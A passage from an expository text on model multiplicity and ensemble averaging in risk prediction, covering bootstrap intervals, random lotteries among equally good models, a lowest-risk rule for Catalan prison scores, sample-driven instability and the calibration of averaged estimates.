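They retrain the model on many bootstrap samples and report an interval containing the middle 95% of a patient's estimates. Unlike a viable prediction range, this interval leaves out the extremes. In one example, they built two models to predict the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. The model built from 500 patients gave one person a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. An interval that wide makes the model nearly useless for this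 patient, but a doctor who saw only the 0.24 could not know that.

Patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival, and wondered how reliable that figure was. This person thought that knowing its uncertainty interval might have changed the treatment, but accepted that some patients and parents would not want the information and that it may not matter if only one treatment is available.

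Giving patients an interval around their estimated risk may confuse or frighten them, because even a single risk is hard to explain. A patient told that their risk of death is 0.3 still doesn't know whether they will be among the 30 in 100 who die or the 70 who survive. The same interval can also mean different things to different people. If a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

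This guidance supports averaging for the decision itself. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy at a risk of 5% or more. His risk is 5.1% according to the fitted model, but the mean of his bootstrap estimates is 4.7%, and they prefer the mean, which is a bagged estimate. They use the mean to make the decision and the spread of the estimates to judge how much evidence lies behind it, which is consistent with the case for averaging.

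The bootstrap interval omits a large source of disagreement because it covers differences between samples of patients but not between ways of building a model. In the ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues, once the sample was large, a patient's estimated risk depended far more on how the model was built than on which patients were in the sample. A bootstrap interval alone would have made that estimate look more certain than it was.

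### Choosing a model at random

Reporting disagreement leaves open who gets the loan or the job. One proposal is to choose at random among the equally good models. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, give a reason to care about this, which is that the same people can be rejected everywhere when many decision-makers use the same model. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, retell the argument using hiring. Employers have always had peculiar criteria, but someone turned down by one could apply to others and would probably find a job eventually. If every employer buys the same screening software, the people it rejects are turned down by all of them, even if an equally good system would have accepted them.

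Suppose ten lenders can choose from a set of equally good models, and 40% of the models would approve a certain applicant. If all ten use the same randomly chosen model, there is a 60% chance that every lender refuses her. If each lender draws its own model, the chance is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If all ten use a majority vote over the whole set, every lender refuses her. Either kind of draw gives her four approvals on average, but she is very likely to get at least one only if the lenders draw separately. If a software company draws one model and sells it to all ten lenders, she still has a 60% chance of being refused by all of them.

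The argument applies only when classifiers are equally accurate. According to Hsu and Calmon, Creel and Hellman see no moral harm in using a classifier that really is the most accurate. Employers may have their own reason to avoid sharing one rule. Meyer and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and a co-author showing that companies that all use the same recruiting software can hire worse employees than they would if each used its own.

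Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries when there is not enough of something for everyone with a claim to it. Suppose a college has ten places left and thirty applicants, and the differences between the applicants' predicted results are smaller than the differences between the models' predictions for the same applicant. Ranking the applicants by their average prediction gives ten a place and the other twenty no chance, because of differences that another reasonable procedure could reverse. A lottery gives each applicant a one-in-three chance, and so gives some weight to every claim.

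People who might be subject to such decisions seem to dislike the idea. Meyer and colleagues surveyed crowdworkers about eight tasks that differed in their stakes, their uncertainty and whether the outcome was a reward or a punishment. Participants first learned what model multiplicity is and had to pass a comprehension check. They rated the fairness of a model, learned that another good model disagreed with it about some people, and rated it again. Then they compared six ways of handling the disputed cases:

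- let a human expert decide
- train a more complex model and use its output
- keep the original model's decision
- give everyone the desirable outcome
- give everyone the undesirable outcome
- choose the outcome at random

Of the six options, participants liked the human expert most and random choice least. They strongly opposed keeping the original model's decision, which is what most developers do. Learning about the disagreement made them more likely to think that outcomes might be unfair, but no more likely to think that using the model was inappropriate. Their preferences varied with the stakes and with whether the task involved reward or punishment.

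The survey is good evidence that an organisation announcing a lottery would meet resistance, but weaker evidence against the two arguments for lotteries. "Choose the outcome randomly" sounds like tossing a coin over someone's future, whereas a draw among models is more likely to produce the outcome that most of them support. The question was also about two systems disagreeing over one decision, while exclusion becomes serious when many organisations share a rule. People may judge a lottery differently after ten identical refusals. Those who prefer human experts are also assuming that the experts have the time and knowledge to do better.

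Supporters of averaging also object that choosing a model at random produces more errors. A random draw has higher expected squared error, and it is less accurate than a majority vote when the majority is informative. If 80% of models would approve a group of applicants, and 80% of the group would repay, a majority vote approves them all and is right for 80% of them. Drawing a model separately for each applicant is right for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on average.

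This suggests a compromise of averaging first, then holding a lottery only among people whose averages are too close to the threshold, or to each other, to separate. This keeps most of the accuracy and addresses the argument about scarce places, but only partly addresses the one about exclusion. If two lenders average over all seeds with the same data and procedure, a second application is pointless for someone well below the threshold. Lenders that use different data or features would still differ because they have different information about the applicant, not because they averaged.

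### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

A lottery uses chance to share out the risks of wrongly keeping people in prison and wrongly releasing them. Singh and Castillo argue that the institution should bear the uncertainty instead. They propose a lowest-risk rule for Catalan prisons, which gives each prisoner the lowest score from any model in the set. A prisoner is therefore labelled high-risk only if every model labels them high-risk. This is the unanimity rule, except that when the models disagree, the prisoner is labelled low-risk instead of being referred to a reviewer.

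The reasons given for the rule are partly legal. *Favor rei* is the principle that doubt should be resolved in favour of the defendant. Some doubt is unavoidable, because Spanish prison law calls for a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour. Prisoners normally cannot see how a tool calculates their score, and have little chance of discovering that an equally valid model would have treated them better. The rule automatically gives them the result a successful appeal would have.

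Singh and Castillo tested this rule with the 78 scoring systems described earlier. Because these all agree about most prisoners, the rule can change the outcome for only about 30% of them. The systems' error rate does not by itself guarantee this much agreement. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average self-consistency for models with a given error rate. At an error rate of 35%, typical of their single scoring systems, the limit is about 54%, well below the 91% they observed. The models agree so often because they mostly make the same mistakes. At that error rate and 91% agreement, two models share nearly nine in ten of their errors, and no rule for settling disagreements can correct those.

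The test set contained 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison within five years for a new offence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model labels correctly.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders labeled high-risk | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, the tool in use | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
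| CatBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scoring system | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk rule over 78 systems | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The lowest-risk rule also had higher balanced accuracy than the three other methods Singh and Castillo tried: an ensemble, a random choice of model for each person, and a highest-risk rule. Differences in error rates between groups remained comparable as long as the models were within 3% of the best.

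The last column shows the rule's drawback. Compared with a single scoring system, the rule wrongly labels about 200 fewer people as high-risk but misses about 77 more reoffenders. It is an improvement only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labeling someone high-risk. People will disagree about that, especially because the figures do not separate minor offences from violent ones. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety, and note that the tool currently in use misses far more reoffenders.

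The rule's balanced accuracy is almost the same as a single system's, 70.6% against 70.0%, so it mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. A developer could make the same kind of exchange by averaging the scores and raising the threshold, which would make the choice explicit and let an official adjust it. The published comparison varies how close a model has to be to the best one, but does not test an ensemble with a higher threshold, so it can't show that the lowest-risk rule is the better way to be lenient.

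A gap in the training data also helped the rule on the test set. A person can be confirmed as a non-reoffender only after five years out of prison, so the training set included reoffenders released in 2015–2018 but no non-reoffenders from those years. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training set were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test set. The single scoring systems wrongly labeled 26% of non-reoffenders high-risk in training and 43% in the test. Because the rule only ever lowers scores, it could correct many of these errors. On the training data, where the models were not overestimating risk in this way, the rule's balanced accuracy was 73.6%, lower than a single system's 75.8%. Singh and Castillo reply that any tool trained on recent releases will have the same gap in its data. That is true of prisons, but a hospital that learns its patients' outcomes within a month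 doesn't have this gap.

Other features of the case may not apply elsewhere either. Most people in the test set did not reoffend, which gives an advantage to a rule that favours the low-risk label. The models were all simple scoring systems from one jurisdiction, and nobody has tested whether prison staff would make better decisions with the new scores. A low score also doesn't always benefit the person being scored. It helps a prisoner who asks for parole, but prisons in Catalonia also use risk levels to design rehabilitation programmes, and a patient with a possible tumour gains nothing from the most optimistic of 78 estimates. Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive measures.

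Like any unanimity requirement, the rule also makes a prisoner's label depend partly on how many models the developer happens to train, which has nothing to do with the prisoner. Suppose 2% of the models that a procedure could produce would label a prisoner low-risk. With 10 models, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. With 78 it is 79%, and with 500 it is practically certain. Adding models makes an average more stable, but it can only lower the lowest score or leave it unchanged.

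Singh and Castillo's main objection to ensembles is that they are harder to interpret, whereas the lowest-risk rule bases each assessment on one readable scoring system. This is a fair objection to averaging neural networks, but it is much weaker here because each of the 78 systems just multiplies features by weights and adds up the results. Averaging their scores therefore gives a single scoring system of the same form, whose weights are the averages of theirs. Prison staff could read it just as easily, except that they would have to work with weights like 3.4 instead of 3. It would also apply the same weights to every prisoner.

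## Which arbitrary choices remain after averaging

An average of the 78 Catalan scoring systems would not depend on which one the prison service happened to pick. It would still depend on whose records the developers had and which 78 systems they built, so a critic can say that averaging only moves the arbitrariness somewhere else. Luck partly determines whose records end up in the training data, and averaging does little about that. But developers can at least explain why they included the models they did.

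### What the members have in common

The rule that an ensemble's variance falls as σ²/M applies when developers draw new seeds but keep the same data. Two hospitals usually have different data as well. Let σ² now be the variance of a single model's estimate for one person when both the training sample and the seed change. The members of an ensemble learn from the same records, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Call the correlation between two members' estimates ρ. The variance of the sum of M estimates then contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

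Var(p̄) = σ²/M + ρσ² · (M − 1)/M = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding members shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) uses this formula to explain why random forests randomise their trees, because less correlated trees have a smaller ρσ². *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves an exact version for forests and calls the part that remains the covariance floor. This version redraws the training cases' outcomes but keeps their features fixed, so it leaves out the variation from recruiting different people.

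The correlation, ρ, is the share of a single model's variance that comes from the sample. The covariance between two members with the same sample and different seeds equals the variance, across samples, of the prediction averaged over all seeds. A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be either, as *Understanding Random Forests* also shows. If ρ is 0, all the variance comes from the seed, and averaging can remove it. Averaging removes nothing when ρ is 1, because changing the seed doesn't change the prediction.

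Take the person with a mean risk of 0.55, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Members per ensemble | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Disagreement, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.2 | Disagreement, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 47% | 0.150 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.047 | 25% | 0.079 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.1% | 0.068 | 36% |
| No limit | 0 | 0% | 0.067 | 35% |

With a correlation of only 0.2, two infinitely large ensembles trained on different samples still disagree about this person 35% of the time. Each ensemble is only as repeatable as an average of five models trained on separate samples. If mean risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, averaging reduces the share of people in dispute from 17% to 7.6%, and adding more models cannot reduce it further.

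### How much depends on the sample

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the two sources separately. They simulated people whose true risks they knew and trained 100 neural networks under each condition. These are the results for a network with two hidden layers and people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, at a threshold of about 0.53:

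| What changed between networks | Training records | Width of the middle 95% of estimates | Pairs of networks that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 500 | 0.137 | 6% |
| Training sample | 500 | 0.491 | 40% |
| Seed only | 5,000 | 0.093 | 7% |
| Training sample | 5,000 | 0.154 | 16% |

Miller and Blume call the variation from seeds and the variation from samples comparable, which fits the larger samples much better than the smaller ones. If the networks trained on new samples also had new seeds, averaging over all possible seeds would narrow the range of estimates from 0.49 to about 0.47 with 500 records, and from 0.15 to about 0.12 with 5,000. A logistic regression fitted by a deterministic method had no seed variation, but its estimates still spanned 0.26 across samples of 500.

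More data helped much more. Using ten times as many records cut the range across samples to less than a third of its original size, close to the 1/√n rule for sampling error. By that rule, halving the range requires data on four times as many people, which is usually harder to get than more computing time.

Small samples, which are common in medicine, can make individual risk estimates unstable. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated a disease whose risk depended on one measurement and added ten irrelevant measurements. They drew 1,000 samples of 100 people and fitted each with a LASSO model, a logistic regression whose penalty can set a feature's weight to zero. For one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the estimates ran from 0.14 to 0.85. The mean estimate for the whole population varied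 much less, falling between 0.42 and 0.58 for 95% of the models. With 5,000 people per sample, individual estimates near 0.5 still varied by about 0.1 in either direction.

Riley and Collins then used real records of heart attack patients, retraining each model on bootstrap samples and comparing the new estimates with the original ones. With all 40,830 patients, a logistic regression's new estimates differed from the original ones by 0.003 on average. With 300 patients the average difference was 0.03, and a patient with an original estimate of 0.5 could get a new one anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar analysis of the same records. For an original estimate of 0.2, the new estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.8 with 500 patients and from 0.15 to 0.25 with all of them.

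### Averaging models trained on one sample

A random forest is already an average, so it gives some idea of how much averaging helps. Riley and Collins trained one with 100 trees on 752 patients, using the software's default settings. Its estimates moved by 0.047 on average across bootstrap samples, compared with 0.019 for a single LASSO regression on the same patients. A patient whose original estimate was 0.1 could get anything from 0 to 0.5. Having too few trees can't explain so wide a range, because even if every tree output only 0 or 1, an average of 100 trees near 0.1 would have a standard deviation of 0.03. When Riley and Collins limited the trees to a depth of three, the average movement fell to 0.019.

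Memorisation may explain part of the difference. Riley and Collins tested the forests on the same 752 patients they drew the bootstrap samples from, and each sample leaves out about 37% of them. If a patient died, a fully grown forest estimates a much higher risk for her when her record is in the sample than when it is left out. This would not affect a new patient, and the depth limit prevents most of it. The experiment still shows that averaging doesn't guarantee stability, but it probably overstates how unstable the default forest would be for new patients.

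Bagging varies the records as well as the seed, but every bag comes from the same sample. A model that gives everyone the overall event rate in its training data would estimate 30% at a hospital where 30% of patients have the outcome, and 33% at one where 33% do. Bagging would return the same two estimates. It helps when small changes in the records change a model's estimates a lot, as they do with deep trees. In the chemistry study described earlier, bagging removed about half of the changes caused by new samples. Riley, Pate and colleagues write that ensembles aim to reduce instability but "do not alleviate it", which is a stronger claim than that evidence supports.

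*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) compares a single neural network, a bag of 200 networks, and a network penalised for departing from bootstrap models' estimates. The bag was the most stable, but the paper measures stability as distance from the median of the bootstrap models, and the bag is an average of those models, so it was bound to do well. The penalised network cut this distance on the heart attack data from 0.059 to 0.019, but the bootstrap models were all built from one sample. Showing that either method makes patients' risk estimates depend less on which sample was drawn would require training it on two separate samples and comparing the results.

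### Choosing which models to average

The developer also chooses which models to include in the average, and this choice can reverse a decision. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five types of model from the same six features of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. The models' AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.84, yet a random forest estimated one patient's risk at 0.03 and a neural network estimated it at 0.37.

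At the threshold of 0.02 used in the study, both of those estimates count as positive. Another patient's estimates fell on both sides of it:

| Model | AUROC | Estimate for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.011 |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.84 | 0.028 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.012 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.00 |

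A developer who accepts only models within 0.01 of the best AUROC averages the first three and gets a risk estimate of 0.017, which is below the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.02, the support vector machine also qualifies and the average rises to 0.038. With a tolerance of 0.03, all five models qualify and the average is 0.030. The patient's result therefore depends on a tolerance that is unrelated to her. The last two models were poorly calibrated, which is a good reason to exclude them, but a developer who looked only at AUROC would not have known this.

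The choice of software also affects the set of equally good models. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically train and rank many models. They ran both on 28 data sets with equal time limits, then kept the models within a tolerance of each package's best score, using seven tolerances from 1% to 25%. The packages' best models had similar mean AUROCs (0.856 and 0.852). AutoGluon produced larger sets whose members mostly agreed, while H2O's sets were smaller and had more disagreement at every tolerance.

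The tolerance also changed the mix of models. Neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's sets at a tolerance of 1% and 29.9% at 15%, so they would have more than twice the influence on an equally weighted average at 15%. Some of the difference between the packages may come from Woźnica and colleagues capping H2O at 20 models after the server ran out of memory. They also compared the sets rather than averages taken from them. The models in one set can disagree much more than those in another, yet the two sets can have nearly the same average for each person.

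Averaging over more model types still leaves arbitrary choices. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) defines a Rashomon set that covers several model types and their settings, and approximates it with a random sample of models. An average over that sample depends on how densely the search covers each type. Suppose that in the two-feature example, a search returns three near-copies of Model 1 and one copy of Model 2. The person with a = 1 and b = 0 then gets (3 × 0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 0.6, and the person with a = 0 and b = 1 gets 0.4. Both have a true risk of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.5 they get opposite decisions because the search happened to find more versions of one model.

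Even when we average over the whole Rashomon set, "equal weights" can mean different things. Suppose the near-best models' risk estimates for one person cover every value from 0.1 to 0.5. Weighting equal intervals of risk equally gives an average of 0.30. Weighting equal intervals of log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its features, gives 0.27. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that the set may also contain models that ordinary training would never produce. An average of trained models may therefore differ from an average over the set.

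Developers make other choices before training starts. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a Rashomon set as the models that might result from different ways of measuring, filtering and processing data. An analyst who processes the data only once will see few of these models. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, cites evidence that preprocessing affects the size of the set and how differently its models behave. In the ovarian cancer study, choices like these changed individual estimates far more than a new large sample did.

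The list of candidates also determines how much averaging improves accuracy. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, study a sequence of linear regressions, each adding one variable to the one before. With ideal weights, averaging can cut the squared error of the best single candidate by at most half. The reduction approaches half only if most of the error comes from variables whose effect is about as large as the noise in estimating it. If a variable's squared effect is nine times that noise, averaging removes only 10% of the error from that variable. Reordering the variables changes the candidates and can change the gain.

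### Equal weights and Bayesian weights

Bayesian model averaging seems to offer a principled way to choose the weights. The analyst gives each model M a prior probability, then updates it according to how well the model predicted the data:

P(outcome | data) = Σ P(outcome | data, M) · P(M | data), where P(M | data) ∝ P(data | M) · P(M)

Unlike Bayesian model averaging, a uniform average over a Rashomon set gives no weight to models outside the set and equal weight to every model inside it, however much their fit differs. Suppose two models' mean log losses differ by 0.01 on 1,000 records, a total difference of 10. Because log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the observed outcome, the data are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under the better model. With equal priors, Bayesian averaging gives that model about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

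The choice of weights can change the decision for the patient with estimates of 9.3% and 40.0%, which came from models whose training losses differed by about 0.01. If the difference is exactly 0.01 in log loss and there were 1,000 records, the Bayesian average is 9.3%, because the first model gets nearly all the weight. The uniform average is 24.7%. The two averages fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for ovarian cancer.

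Averaging over only a set of the best models understates uncertainty because it discards the probability of every model outside the set, as Fan, Pan and McCormick (2026) note in *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs*. They use the set only as a starting point for a search of all the models. Ganesh and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps the Bayesian weights inside the set and rescales them to add up to 1. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) criticizes full Bayesian averaging for taking input from many models that are implausible given the data. Each has a tiny weight, but there may be a great many of them.

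Bayesian weights do not remove the dependence on the sample and can increase it. In the two-feature example, Models 1 and 2 make different predictions for about 500 people in a sample of 1,000, and each of these people's outcomes is equally likely to favour either model. Each outcome raises or lowers the logarithm of the weight ratio by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so after 500 outcomes the logarithm has a standard deviation of about 19. In nearly nine samples out of ten, one model ends up with more than 95% of the weight, and chance determines which. The uniform average gives these people 0.5, their true risk, in every sample.

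Developers more often base weights or cut-offs on validation performance, meaning performance on records kept back for choosing between models. This is sensible when the models differ in quality. But when Lockfisch and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their seed, validation performance predicted test performance poorly, so weights based on it would mostly reflect chance.

### Is a justified set less arbitrary than a seed?

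A defender of averaging can accept all this and still claim progress. A developer can't justify a choice of seed, but can explain why the set excludes poorly calibrated models or why the tolerance is 1%, and a regulator or an applicant can challenge that explanation. In Ganesh and colleagues' terms, averaging replaces an arbitrary choice with one that could be intentional. If the developer has no reason to prefer one architecture over another, the set can include both.

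This is a good reply when the reasons exist, but many of these choices are what Ganesh and colleagues call conventional, made out of habit or convenience, such as a limit of 20 models set by a server's memory. A reason can also justify a range of choices without singling one out. If the models should be nearly as good as the best, a tolerance of 0.01 is as justified as one of 0.02, yet the two led to opposite results for the patient with the suspected clot. A developer who includes more kinds of model must still decide how much weight to give each kind. The reply is strongest when the developer fixes the set of models before training, because someone who sees the results first can pick a convenient set and find reasons for it afterwards.

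How much the remaining choices matter is something an experiment could measure. The heart attack data would suit it, because 40,830 patients are enough for a large test set and dozens of separate training samples of 500. Several teams would first write down their features, preprocessing, model types, tolerance and weights, with reasons. Each team would then train an ensemble large enough for new seeds to make almost no difference. On the same test patients, the researchers would count how often decisions differ between:

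- two single models from one team that differ only in their seed
- two teams' averages, trained on the same sample
- one team's averages, trained on different samples

If two teams' averages disagree less often than two single models with different seeds, averaging has removed more arbitrariness than the choice of set adds. If they disagree more often, the critic is right about these data, unless outcomes show that one team's estimates are clearly better. In that case the evidence favors that team's set, and the choice is no longer arbitrary. The comparison between samples would show how much disagreement remains when everyone agrees on the set. With samples this small, there may be little disagreement for averaging to remove. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 records, networks that differed only in their seed disagreed about just 6% of the people with true risks between 0.4 and 0.5,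 so two teams' averages would have to disagree about fewer than 6% of such people to do better.

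## Whether averaged risk estimates are calibrated

Two teams' averages can agree about every patient and still both be wrong in the same direction, even when every model in both ensembles is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that an average of calibrated risk estimates is calibrated only if the models agree about everybody. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result from yes-or-no outcomes to forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

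### A proof for two models

Let y be 1 if a person has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' estimates. Take everyone to whom Model 1 gives 0.3. If the model is calibrated, 30% of them have the outcome, so the mean of y·p₁ in this group is 0.3 × 0.3, which is also the mean of p₁². The same holds for every other value of p₁, so over the whole population

mean of y·p₁ = mean of p₁²

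Any calibrated estimate has to satisfy this equality. Model 2 does, and the average p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2 would have to as well. For the average, the two sides are

mean of y·p̄ = ½ · mean of p₁² + ½ · mean of p₂²

mean of p̄² = ¼ · mean of p₁² + ½ · mean of p₁p₂ + ¼ · mean of p₂²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

mean of y·p̄ − mean of p̄² = ¼ · mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

The right-hand side is zero only if both models give the same estimate for each person, so the average of two calibrated models that differ cannot be calibrated. With more than two models, the gap equals the mean spread of their estimates. For two models, this is a quarter of their mean squared difference.

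Each member's mean estimate equals the overall frequency of the outcome, so the average's mean estimate does too. The gap is also always positive, so outcomes tend to be more common than the average predicts where it is high, and less common where it is low. This makes the average underconfident. It errs towards the overall frequency, which may be far from 0.5. If 5% of people have the outcome, someone with an average of 0.2 probably has a risk above 0.2.

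The size of the error depends on how much the members disagree. If they are calibrated, the straight line that best converts averaged estimates into observed frequencies multiplies each estimate's distance from the overall frequency by

1 + (mean spread) / (variance of the averaged estimates across people)

Suppose the averaged estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 across people. If the members' estimates for a person typically differ from their average by 0.05, the average should be about 6% farther from the overall frequency, which matters for few decisions. If they typically differ by 0.15, it should be 56% farther, so someone whose average is 0.2 above the overall frequency should have an estimate about 0.31 above it.

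### A misplaced estimate and its repair

In the two-feature example, both models are calibrated. Their estimates differ by 0.4 for half the population, so their mean squared difference is 0.08 and the gap should be 0.02. A direct calculation gives 0.29 − 0.27 = 0.02.

| a | b | Share of people | True risk | Average | Average after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
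| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The average is correct for people on whom the two models disagree, but wrong for those on whom they agree. When both models give 0.7, Model 1 bases its estimate on a = 1 and Model 2 bases its estimate on b = 1. Together, these two facts should raise the estimate above 0.7, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two estimates.

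Suppose that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.2. People with a = 0 and b = 0 have an averaged estimate of 0.3, so they get a positive label although their true risk is 0.1. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per person in this group is 0.9 with a positive label and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 with a negative one. The reverse happens to people with a = 1 and b = 1 at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.5 the miscalibration does no harm.

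Averaging did not create this mistake, since each member also gives these people 0.3. But no adjustment to Model 1's outputs could fix it, because Model 1 gives 0.3 to everyone with a = 0, and 30% of that group do have the outcome. The people with a true risk of 0.1 are the only ones with an average of 0.3, so changing that value to 0.1 would correct their estimates without affecting anyone else's.

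Recalibration can correct these averages. The developer checks held-out records, finds that 10% of the people with an average of 0.3 had the outcome and 90% of those with an average of 0.7 did, and changes the outputs to 0.1 and 0.9. This lowers the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.17, the same as for the true risks. Reconcile had left these two groups uncorrected.

In real data few people share exactly the same average, so developers usually recalibrate it by fitting a curve. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, the beta-transformed linear pool, passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. With both of the distribution's parameters set to 5, the curve turns 0.3 into 0.099 and 0.7 into 0.901. A developer who has all the features can instead fit one model to them. Gneiting and Ranjan call pooling the information theoretically optimal, but they quote Dawid and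 two co-authors, who thought it would almost always be unattainable, for reasons including company confidentiality.

### Why averaging often helped neural networks

Ensembles of neural networks were long considered better calibrated than single networks, which seems to conflict with the proof. They gained this reputation because the single networks were usually overconfident.

We can measure overconfidence with two Brier scores. Calibrated estimates of p have a Brier score of p(1 − p), so the mean of p(1 − p) over everyone is the score that a set of estimates implies. Overconfidence is the actual score minus the implied one. It is zero for calibrated estimates and negative for underconfident ones. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula that amounts to

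overconfidence of the average = mean overconfidence of the members − 2 × (mean spread)

In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2026) proves that the same term, twice the disagreement, appears for a family of scores. The factor of two arises because averaging lowers the actual score by the mean spread, as the ambiguity decomposition shows, and raises the implied score by the same amount. In the two-feature example, each member's actual and implied scores are both 0.21, while the average has an actual score of 0.19 and an implied score of 0.23.

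Whether the average is underconfident therefore depends on why the members differ. If they rely on different information, as Models 1 and 2 do, each can be calibrated while their average is underconfident. If they differ only by random-seed noise around a calibrated average, each member is overconfident. Some of the people a member gives 0.9 have that estimate only because noise raised it, so fewer than 90% of them have the outcome. Averaging removes the noise and so corrects the overconfidence. Real ensembles can fall anywhere between these two cases, so a developer has to check the average against outcomes.

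Rahaman and Thiery showed both effects on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped predictions by the probability of the predicted class and averaged the gap between that probability and the share of correct predictions. The Brier scores in the table are sums of the squared errors for all 100 classes.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) | Brier score |
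|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 0.396 |
| Average of the recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.331 |
| Average, then recalibrated | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.303 |

Averaging the overconfident networks reduced the calibration error, but averaging the recalibrated ones made it six times as large. That second average still had a much better Brier score than a single recalibrated network, so poor calibration is a reason to correct an average but doesn't show that averaging was a mistake.

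Adding members to an ensemble can worsen calibration while improving the Brier score. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 images in ten classes, using mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images and tends to make networks underconfident. The calibration error was 7.3 points for one network, 12.4 for an average of four and 13.9 for an average of 15. Over the same range, the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Recalibrating the average of 15 reduced its calibration error to 3.2 points and its Brier score to 0.406.

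Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing confidence with accuracy. An ensemble's confidence in its predicted class is the mean of the probabilities its members assign to that class. Each member assigns its highest probability to its own predicted class, so the ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the members' mean confidence. If the members are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. An ensemble with higher accuracy than that mean must therefore be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. For Rahaman and Thiery's recalibrated networks, the gain was 7.6 points.

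If the single networks were overconfident by 9.8 points throughout, their mean confidence was about 80.6%. By the same inequality, the average's confidence was no higher. Its accuracy was 78.4%, so on balance it was overconfident by at most 2.2 points. Most of the remaining error, the 5.9 in the table, was probably underconfidence, which means averaging had already lowered confidence too far.

### Recalibrating before, after or during averaging

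Most of these experiments used temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no outcome, this method converts a risk estimate into log-odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts back. A temperature above 1 pulls estimates towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out records. With an ensemble, they can do this in three ways:

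- calibrate each member separately, then average
- average first, then calibrate the average
- calibrate jointly, with one temperature for all members, chosen to suit their average

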